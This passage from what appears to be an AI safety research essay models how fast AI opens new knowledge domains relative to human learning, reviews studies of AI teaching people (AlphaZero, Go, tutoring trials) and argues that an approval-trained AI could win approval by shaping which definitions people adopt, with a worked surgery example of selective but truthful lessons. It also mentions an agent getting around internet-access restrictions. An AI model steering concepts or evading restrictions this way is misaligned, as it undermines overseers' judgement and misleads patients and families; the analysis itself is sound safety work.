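| 4 | 32 | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| 5 | 64 | 124 | 10 | 114 |

After five years, people understand 10 of the 124 domains, mainly because the number AI opens each year doubles while people learn at a constant rate. If AI opened 4 domains every year, people would understand 10 of 20, and if both rates doubled every year, they would understand 62 of 124. No evidence yet shows that the number of domains open to AI doubles every year, and one large release of mathematics can't show it. Actu Alt Plus reports that the 372 problems belong to 17 established disciplines, so they are far from being 372 new domains.

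People may also need only a few concepts from each domain. Those who believed in miasma didn't have to master virology before deciding whether to release the altered virus. Suppose mastering a domain takes 50 concepts, but 5 are enough for the questions that affect a decision. People who can learn 100 concepts a year could then prepare 20 domains a year instead of 2. They would keep up with AI for three years, and after five they would be ready for 68 of the 124 domains. But after ten years they would be ready for only 168 of 4,092. A tenfold improvement in learning gains them a little over three years, because three doublings multiply the number of new domains by eight.

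Sharing concepts between domains could help for longer. For example, what people learn about contagion from flu also applies to measles. If the average number of new concepts per domain halved each year while the number of new domains doubled, people would have the same amount to learn every year and might never fall behind. But this condition is demanding. If each domain needed 5 new concepts in the first year, the average would fall to about 0.3 in the fifth, so most domains opened that year would have to require no new concepts.

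The model treats learning as a fixed yearly total, although different specialists can study different domains at the same time. Suppose there are enough specialists for every domain, but each domain takes them five years to learn. After five years, they would have finished only the first four domains. In the long run, about one domain in sixteen would be ready, because the number of domains AI has opened doubles four times during the five years it takes to learn one. Hiring more specialists wouldn't change that share. This version fits the evidence better in one respect, since the studies of learners mainly show how long a concept takes to learn, not how many concepts a society can learn at once.

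A large backlog isn't dangerous in itself if every AI stays out of the domains in it. But people lose whatever good AI could have done there, and they come under growing pressure to relax the readiness test. Whether they can safely wait depends on what rival AIs do in the meantime.

### Slowing AI down

People could also shrink the backlog by slowing the rate at which AI opens domains. In the model, if the number of new domains doubled every two years instead of every year, AI would open about 45 in five years instead of 124. People would still understand only 10 of them, but the backlog would fall from 114 to 35.

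Several people at AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and seek cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

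A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic over safety concerns the same day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026). He warned that AI could kill all humans. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

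These reasons concern losing control of AI and the harm it could do. They don't depend on any view about vague concepts, so even someone who thinks every human question has a clear answer could accept them. A slower pace would give people more time to learn, whatever the reason for slowing down.

In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Mark Xu remarked that the world may grow strange much faster than people can understand it, which is closer to the worry behind the backlog model. He gave no estimate of either speed and didn't conclude that AI should wait. He proposed a reporter that answers plain questions correctly, which even a careful group would need if other people's AIs didn't follow staged learning.

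## Whether AI can teach people concepts they lack

People could also keep the backlog small by learning faster, and a powerful AI might be an excellent teacher. But it can be hard to tell whether someone understands an AI's answers or is only repeating them, so any claim that AI has taught people a concept needs a test of what they have learned.

### What it takes to have a concept

Suppose an AI teaches people who believe in miasma what contagion is. It describes a hundred outbreaks and says which were contagious. A week later the learners classify all hundred correctly, but they may have memorised the list. A better test would include outbreaks they haven't seen, such as ten guests who fall ill after eating the same spoiled fish. A learner who calls this outbreak contagious may have learned only that contagion makes many people ill at once.

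A learner should also be able to explain where the concept stops applying. Someone who has learned the concept of contagious disease, for example, should be able to explain why it excludes tetanus. Tetanus comes from a bacterium, as many contagious diseases do, but people get it through wounds and don't pass it on. Some experts who can't put their knowledge into words could instead show that they know a concept's limits by separating cases just inside them from cases just outside.

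Finally, a learner should notice when the AI misapplies the concept. Even an honest AI might use "contagious" differently from its listeners, and somebody has to spot the difference. Experimenters could test this by planting false verdicts among true ones and calculating:

score = share of false verdicts rejected − share of true verdicts rejected

Without the subtraction, someone who rejected every verdict would get a perfect score. With it, that person scores 0, as does someone who accepts every verdict. A learner who rejects four out of five false verdicts and three out of fifteen true ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

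Not everyone would have to pass, since most people can rely on experts. But if nobody can catch the AI's mistakes, people who study a domain before opening it are trusting the AI about as much as if they hadn't studied it.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They first posted the work in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

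AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. For each position along these lines, the researchers recorded the activations, the numbers that the position produces in one layer of the network. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a non-zero vector *v* that satisfies:

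*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ, for every *t*

Such a vector picks out something, perhaps king safety or piece activity, that is at least as strong at every step of AlphaZero's plan as in the alternative. When the plan avoids something, that thing is instead no stronger at each step than in the alternative. The researchers favored vectors with few non-zero entries, and compared AlphaZero's chosen line with several rejected ones to reduce noise. To find ideas that AlphaZero acquired late in training, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

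The researchers eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors by testing whether each could be used to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned more slowly.

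To check for novelty, the researchers kept only the vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in a hundred survived both filters. The novelty check shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of people's, but it doesn't show that no person has ever had the idea.

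Narrow elicitation wouldn't require any of this, but the method interests people who work on ELK. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* points out that some of them hope techniques that need no human labels will keep working on AIs that know more than people do.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, different for each player. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

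| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still more than twice this larger error, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

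A bigger weakness is that no grandmasters practised on random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers did make this comparison with their AI students. The players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles or began to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for top players, who look for non-obvious ideas anyway. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

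One puzzle shows what it means to know the limits of such an idea. White can develop a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seems to waste time, but the pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if Black hasn't moved the pawn.

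A player who had the concept would refuse the sacrifice when the pawn was still on its starting square. The final puzzles couldn't test for this, because the concept applied in all of them. The grandmasters also never had to spot a faulty plan among AlphaZero's. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none right out of four to two, yet the researchers themselves found it hard to say what its puzzles had in common. They suggest that in future players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would be a good way to find out which positions an idea fails in.

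Such ideas may be hard to describe because strong play relies on parts of a network that don't resemble human thinking. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

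### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from the board game Go covers many more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and from 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than any human. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Professionals now study with such programs constantly but are not allowed to consult them during matches, so any improvement in their match moves is their own.

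Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, assessed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program, KataGo, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best move available. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Moves that made a game unlike any on record had been about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before the programs appeared, but were only about 0.09 points worse afterward, even though the other moves had improved too.

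Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found something similar in 30 moves from each of 24,973 major Go games. Before the first public AI program was released, professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or nearly a third, mostly because players made fewer and less serious mistakes. Younger players improved the most.

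*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that Shin and colleagues' data show a minimal effect on human performance. Each move did improve only slightly, but if the gains that Choi and colleagues measured simply add up, a player making half of those 30 moves would gain about 11 percentage points against an opponent who had learned nothing. Players may not notice this gain, since their opponents have improved as well.

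A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes, such as better coaching. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether players had improved by memorising the program's moves. The human moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, had also improved. So had moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommendations. The increase in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the record, so that copies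 of those moves did not count as novel.

These checks make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show that players understood why the programs' moves were good. The programs mostly supplied winning probabilities without reasons. A player could learn from thousands of these that a certain shape is usually bad, and apply this to new positions, without knowing the exceptions.

Other studies found more signs of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that human moves have matched the program's far more often since 2017. It also describes an experiment with a planning task in which each participant learned from the one before. When an algorithm with unfamiliar strategies took a turn in the chain, the next person did better, but the benefit soon disappeared as people passed on what they had learned. *The dual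 edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves professionals play in a corner of the board. Players discovered new patterns after 2017, but the best players also came to rely on fewer patterns overall.

Chess players haven't had the same sudden improvement as Go players. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady progress over four decades, but no significant effect so far from the new generation of neural-network programs. Chess players had been training with very strong computers since the 1990s, whereas Go players had nothing comparable until 2017. Chess players may have had less to learn from the newest programs, or what was left may have been too hard to learn just by watching.

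### Trials of learning with AI

Most learners are not professionals, and they can now use AI systems that can explain themselves in ordinary language. Researchers can also randomly assign these learners to different kinds of help, which makes it easier to tell what caused any change.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session they practised, then took an exam on the same material without AI. For practice, some classes had only textbooks and notes, some could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

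During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but did not detectably improve what they could do alone.

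Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar drawback among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study. They asked 52 people, mostly junior engineers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

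The gap was widest on questions about debugging, where participants had to recognise that code was wrong and explain why. This is close to the skill of noticing an AI's mistakes. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been the people who most wanted to learn.

Some trials had better results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. Half the students had the AI lesson first. The median student learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, and in less time. However, students took the tests right after the lessons, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

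A trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) came closer to measuring whether learners can use what they know in new cases. The 165 pupils, from five British secondary schools, got help by text chat when they answered a mathematics question wrongly. The help came from either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils who had worked with the AI answered the first problem of the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, against 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The trial was exploratory, and with so few pupils the difference is uncertain.

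The design of the help clearly matters, because a system that hands over the answer removes the work through which people learn, and many will take the answer if they can get it. But in all three trials, the designed tutors relied heavily on people who already had the concepts. Teachers in Turkey supplied the solutions and listed the mistakes students usually make. Harvard instructors wrote step-by-step answers for their tutor to follow, and in Britain human tutors checked the messages. Nobody could do this for the organisms in Europa's ocean, because nobody would understand them yet. The AI would have to work out for itself which mistakes people were likely to make, and nobody could check its lessons beforehand.

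### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because there were no words for what AlphaZero was doing. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining such words. They argue that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, so familiar words will often misdescribe what a machine has learned. A useful new word would be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

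A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In this method, the researchers add an invented word with its own embedding. They train only the new numbers, using examples of responses that do and don't have some property, until putting the word in a request makes the model produce responses with that property.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with one word for the length of a response and another for variety among responses. The first let people influence how long the model's answers were, and the second made repeated answers differ more. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments showed that a person can give a machine a word for a human idea. The researchers did not teach anyone a machine's idea, which is harder and is what staged learning requires.

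A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), moved a little closer to that. Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain in plain language what their new words meant. They checked each explanation by putting it into a request in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed this check but would be useless to people. For example, the ordinary word "lack" made a model's answers shorter, but an English speaker wouldn't understand "a lack answer" to mean a brief one.

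Explanations meant for people need to be tested on people. Researchers could give volunteers a model's definition of a new word and see whether they can apply it to new cases, find its limits and catch planted mistakes. They could then compare these volunteers with others who, like the grandmasters, saw only examples. Even a word with no explanation might help, as number words help children in Carey's account. A name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would at least let players discuss it, collect cases and disagree about which ones count.

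### Where nothing plays the part of checkmate

The rules of chess decide who wins, so a grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's plans can test it by playing it out. Schut and colleagues could therefore reasonably treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer. The program isn't infallible, but its games are strong evidence that it is good at winning.

The same feature limits what games can show about staged learning. Whether a move leads to a win against perfect defence already had a determinate answer before AlphaZero existed. The grandmasters became better at finding such answers, but the range of questions with determinate answers didn't grow. Their results are encouraging evidence that people can absorb ideas from a machine, but they leave open whether such ideas can give an answer to a question that had none.

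In some practical subjects, as with checkmate in chess, people can test what an AI taught them against an outcome they can recognise without its help. Suppose an AI teaches doctors to see a new pattern in scans and claims that the pattern predicts heart attacks. Doctors can already recognise a heart attack, so if the AI has taught them badly, their predictions will eventually fail. They may have to wait ten years to find out, though, and they might never know if they treat everyone who has the pattern.

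Suppose surgeons want to replace a patient's dying neurons with an implant, and people can't say whether she would still be the same person afterwards. An AI offers the surgeons a new concept, "continuous", and shows them many patients who are or aren't continuous. They learn it well enough to classify new patients correctly, explain the borderline cases and notice when the AI gives a false verdict.

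The surgeons pass every part of the test for having the concept. But suppose that, under this concept, a patient counts as continuous when her memories survive, even if she no longer cares about her children. The surgeons would then call her operation a success, and nothing that happened to her later would prove them wrong, because continuity is what they now mean by success. Scoring them against the AI's verdicts would only confirm that they had learned what it taught.

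People therefore can't use the test to decide whether a new concept is a good replacement for their old one. They have to compare the new concept with what they cared about when they asked whether she would be the same person. They can ask whether she remembers her wedding, laughs at the same jokes and still comforts her children when they cry. An honest AI could answer these questions without the new concept, before the surgeons agreed to use it.

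## How AI help can settle which concepts people adopt

The surgeons adopted the concept "continuous" from an AI, and nobody asked why it taught them that concept rather than another. An AI that teaches people about a new domain and then seeks their approval for what it does there can get that approval by bringing about good outcomes, or by teaching a concept that makes easy outcomes count as good. Even an honest AI can do the second, because a well-chosen set of true lessons may be enough to teach such a concept.

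The argument has five premises:

1. An unfinished concept usually has several admissible precisifications, or ways of making it exact.
2. Help from AI affects which of them people adopt.
3. The one they adopt decides which later actions count as good.
4. An AI that learns from approval can therefore gain it by shaping concepts instead of outcomes.
5. People who have adopted a concept can't detect the shaping by using that concept.

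### Fifty operations

A woman has a disease that slowly kills brain tissue. Surgeons can replace the tissue with an artificial kind, 2 per cent at a time, over fifty operations. Her family wants to know whether the woman who comes home at the end will be the same person. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, and two definitions seem workable:

- *Step by step*: she is the same person if no single operation changes more than 2 per cent of her memories, character and attachments.
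- *Overall*: she is the same person if at least 80 per cent of them remain after the last operation.

Both definitions count only changes caused by the operations, so growing up doesn't make anyone a different person. They also agree in the easy cases that someone who has never had an operation is still the same person and that someone who wakes up with a stranger's whole brain is not.

The hospital's AI can plan quick operations, which each preserve 99 per cent of what was there before, or careful ones, which each preserve 99.8 per cent. After fifty operations, this much of her remains:

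quick: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

careful: 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

The careful operations pass both definitions, but the quick ones pass only the step-by-step one. Careful operations also take years longer, which some families resent. Suppose that the percentage of families who approve afterwards depends on the definition they have adopted:

| Plan | Families use the step-by-step definition | Families use the overall definition |
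|---|---|---|
| Quick operations | 90 | 20 |
| Careful operations | 70 | 70 |

If *p* is the chance that people adopt the step-by-step definition, the quick plan's expected approval is 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*). This exceeds the careful plan's 70 when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If people are equally likely to adopt either definition, the quick plan's expected approval is only 55, so the AI gets more approval by operating carefully. But the AI also writes the course that teaches people about the new tissue. If its lessons raise *p* to 80 per cent, the quick plan's expected approval rises to 76, and the AI gets more approval by choosing it, even though patients lose four times as much of themselves as they would under the careful plan.

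Every sentence in the lessons could be true. The AI could teach people that no patient or relative has ever noticed a change after a single operation, that each patient kept 99 per cent of her memories from one operation to the next, and that most of the proteins in a healthy brain are only weeks or months old. It would answer honestly if somebody asked it to compare the first day with the last, but these lessons would give nobody a reason to ask. In a different, equally truthful course, the AI could teach that about 60 per cent of a patient remains at the end, and that a daughter who had been abroad throughout noticed the difference within an hour.

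People who had taken the first course would also do well on the readiness tests. They would all be applying the same definition, so they would agree with one another, and anyone who searched for cases that divided them would find few.

### Whether there is a choice to influence

Sometimes only one candidate concept remains once people have learned the facts. Whatever chemists were taught, they could hardly have ended up with a workable concept of the atom that didn't refer to atoms. If the study of brains showed that everything people mean by "the same person" depends on one thing, teaching could only help them find it sooner, and the argument's first premise would be false.

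That does happen, but "mass" had two candidates and "dead" had several. The two definitions of "the same person" don't differ on any fact either. Everyone could know exactly what each operation did to the woman and still have to choose between the definitions. If epistemicists are right and one of the definitions is correct, the AI's influence is no less worrying, because it could lead people to the wrong one and they would never find out.

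### Words

The best evidence that AI help affects what people adopt concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, and they later extended the study to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation, where speakers have to come up with the words themselves and can't paste in a chatbot's, as writers can.

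For each word, researchers built a comparison from other words whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the frequency of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release, and later fell to 15 per cent below it. By then people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. The frequency of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up.

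The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

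*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports a smaller effect on conversation between people. They were 16 per cent more likely to use words that an AI had used earlier, after it had left. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI became on average 15.1 per cent more common in news writing between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while matched ordinary words became 4.5 per cent rarer. This is weaker evidence of human adoption, because chatbots may have written some of the news.

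These studies show that people pick up a machine's habits without noticing, which supports part of the argument. They don't show that people change which things a concept covers, because somebody who switches from "cup" to "mug" hasn't acquired a new concept.

### Opinions

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

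Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Their attitudes moved towards the bias of an AI assistant that only suggested how to finish their sentences. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than reading ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people had in a sense written the biased views themselves.

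An AI can also persuade openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, usually about 15 minutes long. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than that.

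The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which factual richness also mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual. A persuasive claim may be false, but these results suggest that an AI with a large stock of true and relevant facts could influence people a great deal by choosing which to present.

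People can change their opinion about whether felons should vote without changing their concepts, such as what they mean by "felon" or "vote". Some participants may have come to understand "punishment" differently, but a single agreement scale can't measure that.

### Concepts

No study seems to have directly measured whether AI help determines which precise version of an unfinished concept people adopt. A few experiments come close because they record where people draw the line between categories.

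In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder on average, and the first group called 53 per cent of them sad. An AI trained on those answers exaggerated the tendency and classified 65 per cent as sad. A new group then judged each set, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before working with the AI, this group had called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad. While working with it, they called 56.3 per cent sad in their first answers, and by the last block of trials this had reached 61.4 per cent. When people learned from other people instead, the bias didn't grow.

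These people had begun to sort new faces differently before seeing the AI's judgments of those faces. But the faces had a correct average, so people were making more mistakes. Somebody who adopts the step-by-step definition of "the same person" isn't making that kind of mistake.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used tasks in which the right label is partly a matter of judgement. A language model suggested labels to some of the 410 annotators. These annotators worked no faster, but they felt more confident and gave labels closer to the model's. These tasks are closer to the case of an unfinished concept, but the annotators could see the suggestions as they worked, so the result doesn't show how they would have labelled on their own a week later.

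The choice of examples can also move a boundary. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes earlier work by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some purple dots blue, although nobody had told them anything false about colour. But according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity usually makes people stricter about what belongs in a category, and the direction of the effect depends partly on whether they are told after each answer if they were right. A teacher who wanted to move a boundary would have to know which effect to expect.

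Something similar may happen with a concept that really is open. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion framing changed which mental capacities people thought the models had. Researchers wrote the videos' scripts, so the study shows that framing can have this effect, but not that an AI teacher does.

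A direct test would begin with a concept like "the same person" and two definitions of it that give the same results in familiar cases. Researchers would randomly assign people to AI teachers that present different selections of true facts. A week later, with no AI present, the participants would classify cases where the definitions give different results. If the groups answered differently, that would support the second premise, which currently lacks such evidence.

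A sceptic could accept all these experiments and still expect the influence to fade. "Delve" fell out of favour once people noticed it. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, report that separate populations can converge on similar categories as they grow larger. This suggests that a society might adopt much the same concept whatever its members were first taught.

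But people can easily stop using "delve", whereas a definition of "the same person" would be harder to drop if hospitals wrote it into consent forms and planned thousands of operations around it. Convergence among people who talk to one another also doesn't show what happens when they all talk to one AI. Yakura and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which each person tends to copy their neighbours' words. A single source that never changes its word spreads it much further when it is at the centre of the network than when it is at a random position, and the word reaches people with no direct contact with the source.

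### From a definition to a reward

The woman's family might say that they care about *her*, not about a definition. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise, because a shaped concept has less power over people who ask plain questions about her memories and habits. But many decisions depend on whether she counts as "the same person". A consent form may promise that she will be, an insurer may pay only if she is, and a court may have to decide whether she is still married. A definition also affects what people notice, so relatives who have learned the step-by-step definition will compare her with how she was last week.

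The fourth premise is also open to a practical doubt, because training usually rewards an AI within minutes or days, while a society may take decades to settle a word's meaning. An AI seeking approval could get it sooner by flattering people. But the AI only has to influence the people who judge its work, not how a whole society speaks. Those people may take its course in March and rate its operations in June. Staged learning ties the teaching more closely to the ratings by requiring the lessons to come before the action.

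The experiment with annotators shows a small version of this. The language model scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who hadn't. For some labels, the difference was as much as 0.56 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The scores were higher because the model had helped to produce the labels it was judged against, not because it had improved.

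### Checking a concept from the inside

Surgeons who use the step-by-step definition will count every quick operation as a success, as they did with "continuous". Christiano and colleagues found a related problem when they considered having a computer search for the picture of the world that predicts best, which people would then adopt. They hoped the search would add knowledge about, say, transistors and leave familiar ideas like "diamond" alone. But it might discard "diamond", or keep the word and change its meaning. In a footnote, they call the change of meaning just as bad as the loss, and worse if nobody notices.

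People may not lose their old concepts so completely. *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* describes repeated findings, some based on how quickly people answer, that learning science doesn't erase earlier misconceptions. Someone who has learned how bodies fall still has the old intuition that heavy things fall faster. If the same is true of ideas about persons, the surgeons could compare their new definition with the idea it replaced.

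This seems right, and it limits the fifth premise to what people can detect by *using* the new concept. They can still step back and compare it with the old one, but this is harder than it sounds. Because the old concept was unfinished, they can't use it to show that the new one is wrong, only that it leaves out something they used to care about. And surgeons who train ten years later may learn only the new definition and have nothing to compare it with.

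### Influence with and without a motive

An AI's influence on concepts could arise in several ways, and they call for different degrees of suspicion.

In *deliberate steering*, the AI works out that quick operations will win more approval if people adopt the step-by-step definition, and plans its lessons accordingly. This requires the AI to have a goal that the lessons serve and to understand how its pupils will respond.

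Training for approval could have the same result without anyone planning it. Developers might try many versions of the course and keep those followed by the highest ratings. If versions that never compare the first day with the last happen to leave families happier, the developers will keep those versions. This could happen without the developers or the AI thinking about definitions, so a search for a hidden intention would find nothing.

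Many people could also end up with the same concept because they learned from the same few models. This could happen without any reward, and the shared concept may bring the AI no advantage. This case leaves out the fourth premise, but it still makes staged learning less reliable. In the comparison of psychiatrists, American usage looked settled until somebody tested British doctors. If everyone has learned from the same models, there may be no differently taught group left to test.

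Researchers chose the direction of influence in the opinion experiments, so those experiments show what an AI can do when someone sets it to persuade. Nobody told ChatGPT to spread "delve" through podcasts, and it gained nothing when people started using the word. Glickman and Sharot's AI exaggerated a bias because doing so helped it predict inconsistent human answers. These findings show that AI has the means to shape a concept to win approval, but they are not evidence that any existing AI has done so.

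Uniformity has had the most direct study. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again. In their mathematical model, *n* people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes measurements of her own, the AI combines everyone's current estimates, and people treat its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already contains their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice and pass the result back to the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if:

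*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 in both directions are enough for the estimates to run away from the truth. This assumes that the AI trusts each person just as much when there are more of them. If it gave each of *n* people a weight of 1/*n*, the *n* would cancel, and the estimates would run away only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. An open concept has no true value, so the loop would produce only agreement, which people might mistake for a discovery.

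Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree by similarity and measured diversity by how far apart randomly chosen pairs were. For concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Diversity also turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, though they don't claim to know why. They call this early-stage evidence. The measure records which subjects people raise, not how they understand them, so it would miss differences between users who all ask about death but mean different things by it.

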